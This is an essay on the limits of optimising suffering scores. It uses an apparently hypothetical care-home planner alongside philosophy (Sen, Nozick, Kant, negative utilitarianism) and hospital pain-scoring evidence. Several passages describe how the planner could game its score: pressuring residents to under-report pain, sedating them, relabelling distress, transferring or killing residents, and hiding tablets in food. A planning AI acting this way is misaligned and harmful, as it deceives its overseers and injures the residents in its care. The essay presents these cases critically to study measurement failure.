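In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. If the share of care home residents who keep up their weight rises from 60% to 85%, people are probably eating better. But many of the other 15% may be dying, and dying people often lose their appetite. To raise the figure further, the planner would have to press food on people who don't want it. Records from ordinary homes would not show this problem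 if none of those homes had raised the figure that high.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a planner's own action breaks the link between a sign and what it indicates. Residents in less pain come down to lunch more often, so a planner might treat attendance as evidence of comfort in residents who can't speak. If it then tells carers to wheel everyone down, attendance rises and pain stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the planner's model of the original relationship is correct.

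In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. According to a story that may be a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Suppose the care home's owners pay a bonus whenever a resident's pain drops during a shift. A carer can earn it by delaying the morning painkillers until after the first reading. The drops she records are real, but her residents have spent an extra hour in pain.

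Better instruments and incentives can reduce all four problems. Measuring suffering adds another difficulty, because the reading comes from the sufferer's own answers, facial expressions and movements. A planner can change the reading by changing how she responds, even if she suffers just as much.

### Changing the report

The easiest way to improve a pain score is to change what gets recorded without relieving the pain. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who alters pupils' grades. The care planner could pressure residents to report less pain. If anyone who reports more than 5 has to miss the garden outing for an examination, some residents will report 4. It could also redefine the category, so that staff log moaning at night as "behaviour" instead of pain. Or it could sedate residents who can't speak, which can suppress their grimacing and restlessness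 without relieving any pain.

In principle, better measurement would stop any pressure or redefinition from improving the score, because the residents are still in pain and the figure is false. An outside nurse who questioned residents in private, using a definition the planner couldn't alter, would catch much of it. The owners wouldn't need a theory of dignity to see what was wrong.

Sedation is harder to deal with. If a small dose stills a resident's face while she remains in pain, a better instrument would detect the pain. But a dose that keeps her unconscious all day may end the pain, and then even a perfect instrument would give the planner's figure. Over-sedation is a familiar danger in hospitals, and a score for pain alone gives no reason to avoid it once the patient feels nothing. The owners can object on her behalf only if they also count what she has lost, such as her conversations,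 her lunch and her daughter's visits.

### People who adapt to deprivation

A planner can also reduce suffering by changing what people mind. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. This person's life is still full of deprivation. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only measure of how well someone lives.

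Sen points out that there is no contradiction in learning to be happy without something and still valuing it. If so, a low distress figure is weak evidence even about a person's own priorities.

Sometimes those priorities change too. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't want the grapes, so a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify withholding them. Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences.

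LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's mechanism is narrower than adaptation in general. The fox's mind changes unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, whereas Sen's example involves pressure from other people. Either process could improve a care planner's suffering score. Residents may stop wanting evening walks after months when nobody was free to go with them, or because staff keep telling them that people their age don't go out at night.

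Not all adaptation is suspect. A resident who can no longer garden may come to love the radio, and it would be odd to dismiss her pleasure because she would once have preferred the garden. One possible test is whether a resident would stand by her new preference if she understood how she had acquired it. The radio listener probably would, but a resident who stopped wanting baths because nobody came when she asked might not.

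Better measurement is a partial solution. The person in Sen's example is still ill and overworked, and a score that included illness and working hours would reflect that. Even a planner whose only goal was to reduce suffering would have reason to include them, because contentment can hide distress or break down later. But if he has adapted completely and permanently, his illness and long hours no longer indicate any suffering. Anyone who still thinks he is badly off must believe that something other than suffering matters. Philosophers usually discuss whether anything else does by using the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

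### The blind hens

People don't reliably adapt, but breeders can change what an animal is able to mind. Hens in large flocks pull out one another's feathers and sometimes peck one another to death. Ali (1983), in *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens*, compared sighted hens with hens with inherited blindness, giving each bird either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, ate 44 grams less feed a day and had better feather cover. Crowding affected their performance less.

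In *Staying good while playing God*, Sandøe, Nielsen and colleagues (1999) saw an ethical problem here. If only pleasure and suffering count, and the blind hens don't suffer in other ways, they have better lives than sighted hens. Farmers would then have a moral reason to switch to them. Many people think this is entirely the wrong way to improve animal welfare.

In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, the philosopher Paul Thompson calls blind chickens a conundrum. He reports that they "don't mind being crowded together so much", so concern for each bird's welfare seems to favour them, yet almost everyone he asks is horrified. Thompson divides animal welfare into bodies (injury, disease and death), minds (pain and distress) and natures (the ability to move and behave as the species normally does). Blind hens might do better in body and mind while losing part of their nature. People who think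 an unfelt need doesn't matter will see only an improvement, while others will say that a hen without normal abilities is worse off than one that has them, whatever she feels.

The evidence that blind hens suffer less is thin. According to *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014), Ali called the evidence of lower stress circumstantial, and Ali and Cheng's 1985 study found no physiological sign of a difference in stress. Later experiments on a different blind strain were less encouraging. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) found that blind chicks seemed less stressed than sighted ones when isolated, but weighed less, stayed farther apart and showed abnormal behaviour, such as walking in circles and pecking at the air. In a follow-up experiment described in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, nearly 30% of the blind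 chicks died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones.

Sandøe and Hocking's team conclude that blind hens probably have worse lives. But some of the harm may be specific to that strain. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) examined the strain that Ali had studied and found no significant effect of blindness on body weight.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a bird is calmer or just behaves differently when afraid. An experimenter laid each bird on its back, held it there for 15 seconds and timed how long it then took to get up. Frightened chickens lie still for longer, so this is a standard test of fear. The blind birds were harder to get to lie still and generally got up sooner. But they couldn't see the person handling them, and their mutation disrupts a chemical messenger that the brain may need to make a bird freeze. A blind bird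 might therefore be more afraid than its score suggests.

Better measurement might give enough reason to reject the proposal to farm these particular hens, but it would not settle what to do if breeders produced a bird that really did suffer less. Sandøe and Hocking's team see no objection in principle to breeding such a bird if intensive egg production is going to continue and the change improves welfare without delaying a better solution. Sandøe had been more cautious in 1999, when he and his co-authors suggested that breeders should not deprive animals of natural abilities such as sight, even to improve their welfare.

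The 2014 paper's main argument is that people who object to breeding blind hens struggle to identify a victim. A hen that hatches blind hasn't lost her sight, as a sighted hen would if someone blinded her, and a different breeding programme would have produced a different hen. Appealing to the animal's nature doesn't obviously help, because blindness is part of this hen's nature.

This defence doesn't apply to the care home, where the residents already exist and have wishes. A drug that removed a resident's wish to choose her own bedtime would take something from her, even if she never missed it. Her frustration really would fall, so a more accurate measure of frustration wouldn't reveal the loss.

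Blindness may also reduce the hens' welfare without adding to their suffering. Sighted adult hens spent about 21% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with about 8% for hens blind from hatching. If hens enjoy pecking, this loss would lower a score that included pleasure but not one that measured only suffering.

### Removing the person

The care planner's pain figure is an average over current residents. Suppose 50 of the 60 residents score 80 for pain relief and the other ten score 20, so the average is 70. If the planner sends those ten to another home, the average rises to 80, although nobody's pain has changed. The owners could correct for this by still counting the ten after they move.

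If the owners scored the planner on total hours of pain, killing a resident painlessly would lower the total by preventing all her future pain. An empty home would accurately receive a perfect score of zero.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, raised this problem as an objection to the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Smart called this negative utilitarianism. In its strict form, people's only duty is to minimise suffering. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Under the strict theory, the ruler would have a duty to use it, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. The same reasoning would permit ordinary murder, since the pain of a stabbing is brief and the victim would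 usually have suffered more from later toothache and illness.

Smart conceded that the example doesn't quite work against Popper, who had also proposed principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny. Smart thought those principles could be justified by the misery that tyranny eventually causes. But if that is their only justification, they don't forbid a ruler from killing everyone, because no one would be left to suffer. If the principles also matter apart from the suffering they prevent, they can forbid the killing, but then suffering is no longer the only thing that counts.

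Defenders of negative utilitarianism often reply that killing everyone would not minimise suffering in practice. Knutsson (2019) collects several versions of this reply. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of whose lives are short and painful, and nobody left to help them. If all life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. People who want to reduce suffering also have strong reasons to compromise with those who have other goals. Knutsson acknowledges counterarguments, such as the possibility that surviving humans will spread suffering into space.

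These are good reasons for a real person not to try, but they don't apply to Smart's hypothetical case, in which the weapon works and reduces suffering. They also weaken as a planner becomes more powerful, because a powerful enough planner might be able to prevent life from returning.

A bolder reply is that some suffering is bad enough to justify ending the world. David Pearce's BLTC Research argues that atrocious suffering can compel people to accept negative utilitarianism, whatever they believed before. Most people who reject the theory have never felt anything comparable. This is a serious point about torture, but Smart's objection also applies to a happy world whose only suffering is a pinprick. And even if someone in agony is right about how bad it is, it doesn't follow that everyone else should die to end it.

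Knutsson's main reply is that classical utilitarianism, which subtracts total suffering from total happiness, faces a similar objection. It implies that killing everyone would be right if the killer could replace them with beings whose net total was higher. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, a net total of 60, while the replacements would have 200 and 120, a net total of 80. A classical utilitarian would have to approve of the killing if no better option were available, while a negative utilitarian would have to oppose it because suffering would triple.

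Knutsson considers the classical theory's implication the more objectionable of the two, because killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the animal and the would-be killer, most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither dying nor dangerous.

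Even so, the parallel makes it hard to use Smart's argument as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism. It also means that adding happiness to the score would not fully protect the residents, because a planner scored on average happiness could still gain by replacing gloomy residents with cheerful ones. The owners could remove that incentive by keeping everyone who leaves or dies in the average at her last reading. They would adopt that rule because they already believed that killing a resident is not a way of caring for her. No improvement in measuring pain or happiness would give them a reason to adopt it.

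## Do dignity, autonomy and trust matter apart from the suffering their loss causes?

The owners of the care home object to killing a resident even when her death would reduce suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether such an objection can be sound. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself, so everything else matters only through its effect on what somebody feels. Pluralists think that other things matter in themselves too, and many would include dignity, autonomy and trust. A sum of welfare categories misses all three, each for a different reason.

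### Dignity as a status

For most of its history, the word "dignity" meant high rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, its use for an unearned worth that all people share was not well established until about 1830 to 1850. Philosophers usually trace the modern idea to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it, as one £20 note replaces another. In *Kant’s Theory of Human Dignity*, McManus quotes Kant's distinction between a market price, which reflects what people need, and a "fancy price", which reflects their tastes. A person has dignity, so she has no equivalent. Kant also held that nobody may treat people merely as means. A resident can use her carer as a means of getting dressed, as long as she doesn't treat him merely as a means.

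QALYs work like prices in Kant's sense, because they set the rate at which more comfort makes up for fewer years and let one patient's gain make up for another's loss. A Kantian can accept such rates for allocating nursing hours, but not as a reason to degrade one resident to make others more comfortable.

Waldron (2009) looks for the meaning of dignity in law, because moral philosophers call dignity a status and status is a legal idea. In Waldron's account, modern societies kept the old meaning of dignity as high rank but extended that rank to everyone. A cleaner now has the kind of claim to respectful treatment that once only a lord had, and legal rights specify what that claim includes. This helps explain how human rights charters can describe dignity as inherent and also require governments to establish it. For example, a man held in chains can still be free in law, and chaining him is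 wrong because he has that status.

A status of this kind stays the same however a person is treated. If staff leave a resident undressed in a corridor, they fail to respect her dignity, but she has as much of it as before. The owners therefore can't average her level of dignity with her pain relief. They could count violations instead, but a planner that minimises violations will commit one whenever doing so prevents two. Suppose that having staff wash six residents together today, with the bathroom door open, would save enough time to prevent ten such washes next week. The planner would go ahead, which it may not do if dignity is a limit on how anyone may treat those six residents.

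Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called limits of this kind side constraints. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objects that if it matters so much that nobody interferes with people's rights, it is strange to have no duty to stop others from interfering. Sen would count violations among an action's consequences and would allow extra weight for deliberate ones. He is writing about freedom from interference, but the point also applies to dignity. A home that never degrades a resident, but never stops her visitors from doing so, doesn't take her dignity very seriously. So it remains open whether dignity is an absolute limit or a very heavy weight. Either version requires a way to record or forbid violations, which the owners' average of pain relief and nutrition doesn't provide.

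### Macklin's charge that dignity adds nothing

Some medical ethicists would drop the word "dignity". Macklin (2003), in *Dignity is a useless concept*, argues that appeals to dignity are either slogans or vague restatements of more precise ideas, chiefly respect for persons or for their autonomy. Her example, as described in an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, is the demand for death with dignity. She takes it to mean that patients should decide for themselves about life-sustaining treatment, which "autonomy" already covers. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds versions of this view of dignity as autonomy in both Kant and John Stuart Mill, although for Kant autonomy meant governing oneself by rational principles, and for Mill it was closer to choosing one's own plan of life.

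It seems easy to violate a person's dignity while fully respecting her choices, which should be impossible if Macklin is right. Suppose a carer asks a resident which cardigan she would like, fetches it, and then discusses the resident's bowels with a colleague as if she weren't there. In a reply to Macklin reported by BioEdge (2026), the philosopher Linda Barclay argues that health workers often treat patients as social inferiors, and that this wrong is distinct from any failure to respect autonomy.

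There are also people with no choices to respect. Medical students who practise internal examinations on a woman in a permanent vegetative state cause her no pain and override no wish that she now has, but most people think the practice is wrong. It seems just as wrong if she has been unconscious since birth and never wanted anything, so the wrong doesn't seem to depend on what she would have wanted. It doesn't seem to depend on her relatives' distress either, because the practice still seems wrong if she has no relatives.

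Macklin could reply that she equates dignity with respect for persons *or* their autonomy, and that respect for persons is broad enough to cover the cardigan and probably the unconscious woman. The disagreement is then mostly about vocabulary. Her reply still doesn't support scoring a planner on suffering alone, because the care planner's score omitted respect for persons as well as dignity.

Her complaint has more force when people use the word "dignity" to settle a difficult case. Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup were British infants with devastating brain damage. Their parents wanted treatment to continue. Doctors thought it unlikely that the infants were conscious, though they could not rule out pain, and the courts let the hospitals withdraw life support so that each child could die with dignity. Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, points out that the usual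 foundations of dignity don't support these rulings. If dignity comes from reason or sentience, the infants probably lacked it. If it comes from belonging to the human species or from being loved, ventilation didn't threaten it. One could as easily say that continued treatment upheld it.

Ryan proposes that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about that individual their proper weight, with an attitude of reverence, and acting accordingly. For these infants, the decisive facts were that treatment offered almost no benefit and might hurt. This account explains how staff can disrespect a patient who can't choose. But it also gives Macklin's position some support, because a doctor could have cited futility and the risk of pain without mentioning dignity. Ryan acknowledges that the account provides no decision procedure and can't settle whether a minimal life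 is worth preserving. The concept of dignity seems more useful for ruling out contempt than for choosing between two courses of treatment when loving parents and careful doctors disagree.

### Autonomy and the options nobody took

Sen contrasts a person who is fasting with one who has no food to show that doing something and choosing to do it are different achievements. If the two have eaten nothing for three days, have lost the same weight and are equally hungry, a nutrition score based on their bodies would be the same for both.

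The contrast belongs to Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life, and capabilities as functionings she has a real opportunity to achieve, whether or not she takes it. Formal permission isn't enough. Someone with the legal right to vote lacks the capability if the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. Similarly, residents who are allowed to get up whenever they like lack the capability to do so if no carer is available to help before half past nine.

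Sen observes that economists usually value a set of options only by the best option in it. If a shopper picks one basket of goods from the many she can afford, and every other basket then disappears, standard theory treats her as exactly as well off as before. Sen suggests describing the outcome more fully, by writing *x/S* for choosing *x* from the set of options *S*. If the set shrinks to *T*, she ends up with *x/T*, which is a different outcome even though *x* hasn't changed.

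The care planner's score misses autonomy because it is calculated from *x* alone. In one home a resident eats porridge at eight, having turned down eggs, toast and a later breakfast. In another she eats the same porridge at eight because there is nothing else. Her pain relief and nutrition are the same in both, so the two homes get the same score.

The difference can also affect behaviour. A common axiom of rational choice requires that someone who picks *x* from a set also pick *x* from any subset that contains it. Sen describes a reader who prefers *The Times* to every other newspaper but would switch to another paper, or give up newspapers, if the government insisted that everyone read only *The Times*. The reader's choices are inconsistent under the axiom, but Sen thinks the reader is responding sensibly to a change in what it means to read *The Times*.

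None of this proves that losing an unused option makes a person worse off. Sen separates three questions: how much freedom someone has, how much it contributes to her well-being, and how much it should count in judging a society. A resident who never goes out at night is less free if staff lock the garden door, but that doesn't settle whether her life is worse. Some choices are also trivial, such as one between two equally good washing liquids. Sen's conclusion depends on whether choosing has value of its own. If it does, a measure of outcomes that ignores the alternatives will leave that value out.

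Autonomy is most awkward for a suffering score when a person chooses to suffer. For example, a resident with cancer might refuse a stronger painkiller because it clouds her mind and she is writing a statement for an inquiry into the factory where she used to work. She expects to die before the inquiry reports, she gets no pleasure from the writing, and her pain is 5 when it could be 2. Sen calls the freedom to pursue such goals agency freedom, and distinguishes it from well-being freedom, the freedom to achieve things that are good for oneself. The score counts her choice as a failure by the home, which gives the planner a reason to wear down her refusal.

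Respecting people's choices becomes harder when they have lost some of their ability to choose. A man with dementia may refuse food because he believes the cook is poisoning him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people accept a duty to protect the nourishment and health of those who can't decide for themselves, so for them being nourished and healthy (the functioning) matters more than having the option to be (the capability). But people rarely lose the ability to choose all at once, and the same man may still be able to say whether he wants to sit in the garden.

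### Trust as a relation between people

Trust has received less attention than dignity or autonomy. In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier complained that the great moral philosophers offered hardly a sketch of a theory of trust. She remarked that Plato presumably expected his philosopher-kings to trust their servants not to poison the wine, yet trust isn't among the virtues he examined.

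Baier distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had stayed in bed one morning, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Baier holds that a person who trusts depends on someone else's goodwill and wants that person to act from it, not from fear or by accident. In *Trust*, Baier adds that trusting people also means believing in their competence and being willing to leave matters to their discretion. A resident who lets a carer bathe her, for example, is in his power and cannot specify in advance everything he must not do.

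A person can trust someone without thinking about it. In her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) recalls that she first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability" to ill will that is possible but not expected. She denies that the person must deliberately accept this vulnerability or think about betrayal. This matters in a care home, because a resident with dementia can trust her carer even if she could not explain why.

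In the BBC talk *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warns against treating trust itself as the goal. She argues that people who ask how to restore trust in general would do better to ask how to judge who is trustworthy. Guarantees and proofs are rarely available, so people have to judge from incomplete evidence, some of which public relations experts may have polished. More trust is therefore not always better, since a resident who trusts a dishonest manager would be better off trusting him less. It is desirable for people to trust those who deserve it and to withhold trust from those who don't.

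When staff crush a resident's tablets into her porridge and she never finds out, the wrong is that their conduct no longer matches her trust in them. Hedonists and pluralists disagree about whether this is a loss *for her*, given that her days feel the same, but both can agree that the staff have done something risky.

A score that adds up residents' conditions week by week measures trust poorly for two reasons. First, trust holds between particular people, so a planner that moves carers around can break up many relationships while every resident receives the same number of hours of care. Second, trust changes at irregular times. A resident may need months of small kept promises before she tells a carer that she is frightened of the new nurse. If staff deceive her in March and she finds out in November, the damage to her trust begins in November. By then the planner may have attributed the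 March scores to good management, and it may attribute the November scores to an unrelated cause.

### The hedonist's argument

Hedonists can accept most of this description and still deny that the three goods matter in themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only experience matters in itself.
2. Losing dignity, autonomy or trust therefore matters only if it changes somebody's experience, now or later.
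3. A complete measure of experience would record every such change.
4. A complete measure of experience would therefore omit nothing that matters.

The logic is sound, and the third step is true almost by definition. But a complete measure would have to cover pleasure as well as suffering, for as long as the effects last. It would also have to include everyone affected, including relatives, staff and people who decide not to enter the home after hearing about it. No real score comes close. The argument therefore supports an ideal measure, but it doesn't justify relying on the owners' average of two figures.

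Everything else depends on the first premise. In its favour, nobody who feels agony needs an argument to see that it is bad, whereas a pluralist has to explain why autonomy would still be worth having if it never made anyone's life feel better. Hedonists can also explain why people care about autonomy. People who lose control of their lives, or whose friends deceive them, usually suffer in the end. After a lifetime of seeing this, people may recoil from a deception even when someone assures them that the victim will never find out, perhaps because they don't quite believe the assurance or because their habit of disapproval is too strong to set aside.

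This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle the question in hedonists' favour, because parents and teachers might instil the same reactions if deception were bad in itself. Pluralists can also reply that the reaction persists among people who understand the example and have thought about it for years. To make progress, philosophers need a case in which the experiences are excellent and everything else that might matter is missing.

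### The experience machine

The most famous thought experiment on this question comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In it, scientists have built a machine that can give you any experience you like. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, you would believe that everything was really happening. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them.

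If only experience mattered, plugging in would be an easy decision. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make. Since we have reason to refuse, the argument goes, something besides experience must matter.

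Most people do refuse Nozick's offer. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put it to students, about five in six turned it down. But they may have had reasons that don't bear on hedonism, such as fear that the machine would break, or guilt about leaving their families despite the assurance that everyone would be fine. They may also have shown status quo bias, a tendency to prefer what one already has just because one has it.

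Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could return to reality or stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did. When he said that in reality they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still chose to stay. If contact with reality were decisive, far more of them should have chosen to leave. Weijers later wrote a version meant to remove the bias, about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. People were almost evenly divided on what would be best for him.

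These results weaken the argument against hedonism, because the strong majority that Nozick counted on seems to depend partly on which life people regard as their own. But they don't show that hedonism is true. A pluralist also values pleasant experience, and can consistently choose to stay in the machine to avoid prison. The Monaco answers are as hard for a hedonist to explain as for Nozick, since the students who stayed apparently gave up a more enjoyable life. "Bias" may also be the wrong word for some of what kept them there. Someone who refuses to leave the only family she has known, even after hearing that they are simulations, is showing an attachment, which hedonism doesn't value in itself any more than it values contact with reality.

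The experiments also record what people would choose, rather than what is good for them. The experience machine therefore does not refute the premise that only experience matters, but the premise remains contested. Anyone who builds a planner around it is taking a side on behalf of residents who may disagree.

Pluralists have to say how much their extra goods are worth, a problem that hedonists avoid, at least in principle, by measuring everything on one scale. Hardly anyone would want ambulance staff to let an injured man bleed to death rather than cut off his clothes in a crowded street. A Kantian can say that this doesn't degrade him, since he would agree to it if he could, but that reply won't work for every conflict. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to develop the capability approach after Sen, lists ten central capabilities and argues that governments should guarantee everyone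 a minimum of each, without trading one against another. Her view gives no guidance on which minimum a government should reach first if it can't afford them all. Sen offers even less guidance, since he prefers to leave such weights to public discussion.

### Early signs of suffering or losses in themselves

For a hedonist, the loss of dignity, autonomy or trust is a warning of later suffering. Barclay herself says that people whom others routinely treat as inferiors are more exposed to abuse, particularly if they have cognitive impairments. A carer who talks about a resident as if she weren't there may handle her roughly next month, and the pain score will record only the rough handling.

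Sen pointed out in 1987 that India had had no famine since independence in 1947, although it had less food per head than several African countries that had recently had famines. One reason was political freedom. Newspapers reported starvation early, and opposition parties made it dangerous for a government to do nothing. China had no such press when its harvests failed in 1958, and the famine that followed killed an estimated 16.5 to 29.5 million people. Even a hedonist who saw no value in free speech itself would have had an overwhelming reason to protect it.

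The same comparison shows that an early sign can miss a large loss of life. China's public distribution of food and health care gave it a much lower ordinary death rate than India's, a difference of about 3.3 million deaths in 1981. At that rate, India's extra deaths over nine years would outnumber the deaths in China's famine. Indian journalists were good at exposing sudden starvation but much less effective against chronic hunger. Someone who valued freedom only as a means of preventing deaths would have to count this failure against India's freedom. A pluralist could think that India urgently needed better clinics and still regard its freedom as a separate achievement.

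A narrow score can fail by both the pluralist's and the hedonist's standards. Suppose the care home's staff hide tablets in food for forty weeks, which keeps the weekly pain-relief figure 2 points higher, a total gain of 80. If relatives then find out, residents start to refuse both food and tablets, and the figure falls 10 points below its original level for twenty weeks, a loss of 200. A planner that scores only the next three months would count the gain and miss the loss. The pluralist thinks the staff have wronged the residents from the first hidden tablet, and the hedonist expects the residents to end up in more pain than if the staff had been honest.

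Hedonists and pluralists disagree when discovery becomes unlikely. On these invented figures, the expected loss is 200 times the probability of discovery, so hiding the tablets reduces pain on average if that probability is below 40%. A hedonist who still finds a net gain after counting the effects on relatives, staff and future residents has no objection. A pluralist objects even if nobody will ever find out, though the objection need not be decisive. If hiding the tablets were the only way to spare a resident agony, many pluralists would do it and still think they had wronged her.

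## What happened when hospitals were judged on pain scores and falls?

The figures for the hidden tablets were invented, but two real policies pressed American hospitals to improve a count of suffering. From 2001 their main accreditor required them to assess and manage every patient's pain. From 2008 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, stopped paying them the extra cost of treating injuries from falls on the ward. For each policy, we need to ask separately whether the harm that hospitals counted fell, whether some other harm to health rose, and whether patients lost dignity or autonomy. A rise in another health harm would worry a hedonist as much as a pluralist, so it would be a reason to distrust the score but not to think that dignity matters in itself.

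### Pain as the fifth vital sign

Nurses have long charted temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure as the four vital signs. In 1995 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued that doctors would treat pain better if staff checked it as diligently as the other four. Many patients were getting too little relief, partly because doctors feared that opioids (morphine and related drugs) would cause addiction. The problem was also easy to miss because charts had no space for pain. The health service for American veterans adopted pain as the "fifth vital sign" in 1999, and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. *Effect of Implementing Pain Management Standards* (Narasimhaswamy, Vedi and colleagues, 2006) traces this national requirement to the past undertreatment of inpatients' pain.

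Relias Media's *Pain management*, a column from the time of the new standards, reports national survey results in which only 53% of inpatients and 44% of emergency patients rated the control of their pain "very good". The Catholic Health Association describes a hospital where nurses began asking about pain whenever they took vital signs. The hospital also put rating scales in patients' rooms and gave staff a chart of equivalent doses. The average wait for medication after a nurse's first assessment fell from two hours to 20 minutes.

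Elsewhere, many researchers have failed to show that numerical pain scores improved either treatment or pain, as Diernberger, Clausen and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancer pain assessment and management*. Recording a score doesn't relieve a patient's pain unless someone acts on it, so some hospitals tied treatment to the score.

*The Efficacy and Safety of Pain Management Before and After Implementation of Hospital-Wide Pain Management Standards* (Vila et al., 2005) compared one hospital before and after it began basing treatment on patients' pain ratings. Patients' average satisfaction with their pain treatment rose from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5. Over-sedation reactions to opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days, which would mean about ten more a year in a hospital with 200 occupied beds. Severe over-sedation can stop a patient's breathing, so even a rare reaction may outweigh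 a quarter of a point in satisfaction. In 94% of the cases, staff had already recorded that the patient was becoming less alert, but the treatment rule depended on the pain rating.

A before-and-after comparison without a second hospital can't show that the rule caused the increase. Sicker patients, a change of drugs or the heavier use of opioids across the country at the time could also explain it. Staff paying more attention to pain treatment may also have reported reactions they once would have missed. The benefit is uncertain too, because satisfaction isn't the same as relief, and patients may have been happier just because somebody kept asking about their pain.

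So the satisfaction score improved, and another harm to health probably rose with it. Patients' autonomy could have increased or decreased. Asking a patient how much she hurts, and believing her, gives her some authority over a doctor who thinks she is exaggerating. But a rule that raises the dose when she rates her pain a 7 takes no account of whether she would rather hurt and stay awake for a visitor.

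Diernberger and colleagues list the American Medical Association, the American College of Surgeons, Medicare's administrators and the Joint Commission among the bodies that no longer advocate pain as the fifth vital sign. Under Joint Commission requirements that took effect in January 2018, staff cannot rely on a numerical scale alone and must also assess how pain affects what a patient can do.

Hospitals can assess pain without sedating patients more heavily. A British trial randomly assigned 19 cancer centres either to carry on as usual or to add a bedside tool that staff could learn in 30 to 60 minutes. Staff start with the patient's worst pain, ask what kind of pain it is, choose a suitable treatment, and later check for both pain and side effects. Diernberger and colleagues report that the tool improved relief with no increase in opioid side effects. In a follow-up analysis that the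 researchers hadn't planned in advance, spending on opioids averaged £17.90 per patient with the tool and £25.80 without it, while nerve blocks were more common with the tool (21 of 487 patients, against 4 of 449). Because that analysis was unplanned, the savings are only suggestive. The finding on relief and side effects is firmer because it comes from the randomised trial itself. One likely reason the results differed from those at Vila's hospital is that the tool made checking for side effects routine, whereas a pain rating leaves them out.

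### Did pain scores cause the opioid epidemic?

Some critics blame pain scoring for opioid addiction as well as over-sedation. According to Diernberger and colleagues, the Joint Commission now recognises a direct link between health policy, the numerical pain scale, patients' expectations and opioid addiction. Scoring could plausibly encourage opioid prescribing, since hospitals need accreditation and a prescription is often the quickest way to lower a patient's pain rating.

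The timing fits poorly, though, because opioid prescribing had been rising for most of the 1990s, before the 2001 accreditation standards. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1996 and promoted it aggressively. In 2007 one of its companies pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect of the launch by comparing states. Five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, so that the authorities could keep a copy, and Purdue marketed OxyContin less there. Those states received much less OxyContin per person, and their overdose deaths rose more slowly afterward. The accreditation standards applied in every state, so they can't explain the difference.

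They could still have raised prescribing in every state at once, which a comparison between states wouldn't detect. Marketing and pain scoring were also not fully separate causes. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that Purdue had helped fund the Joint Commission's educational programmes on pain, so some of the company's influence may have reached doctors through the campaign to measure pain.

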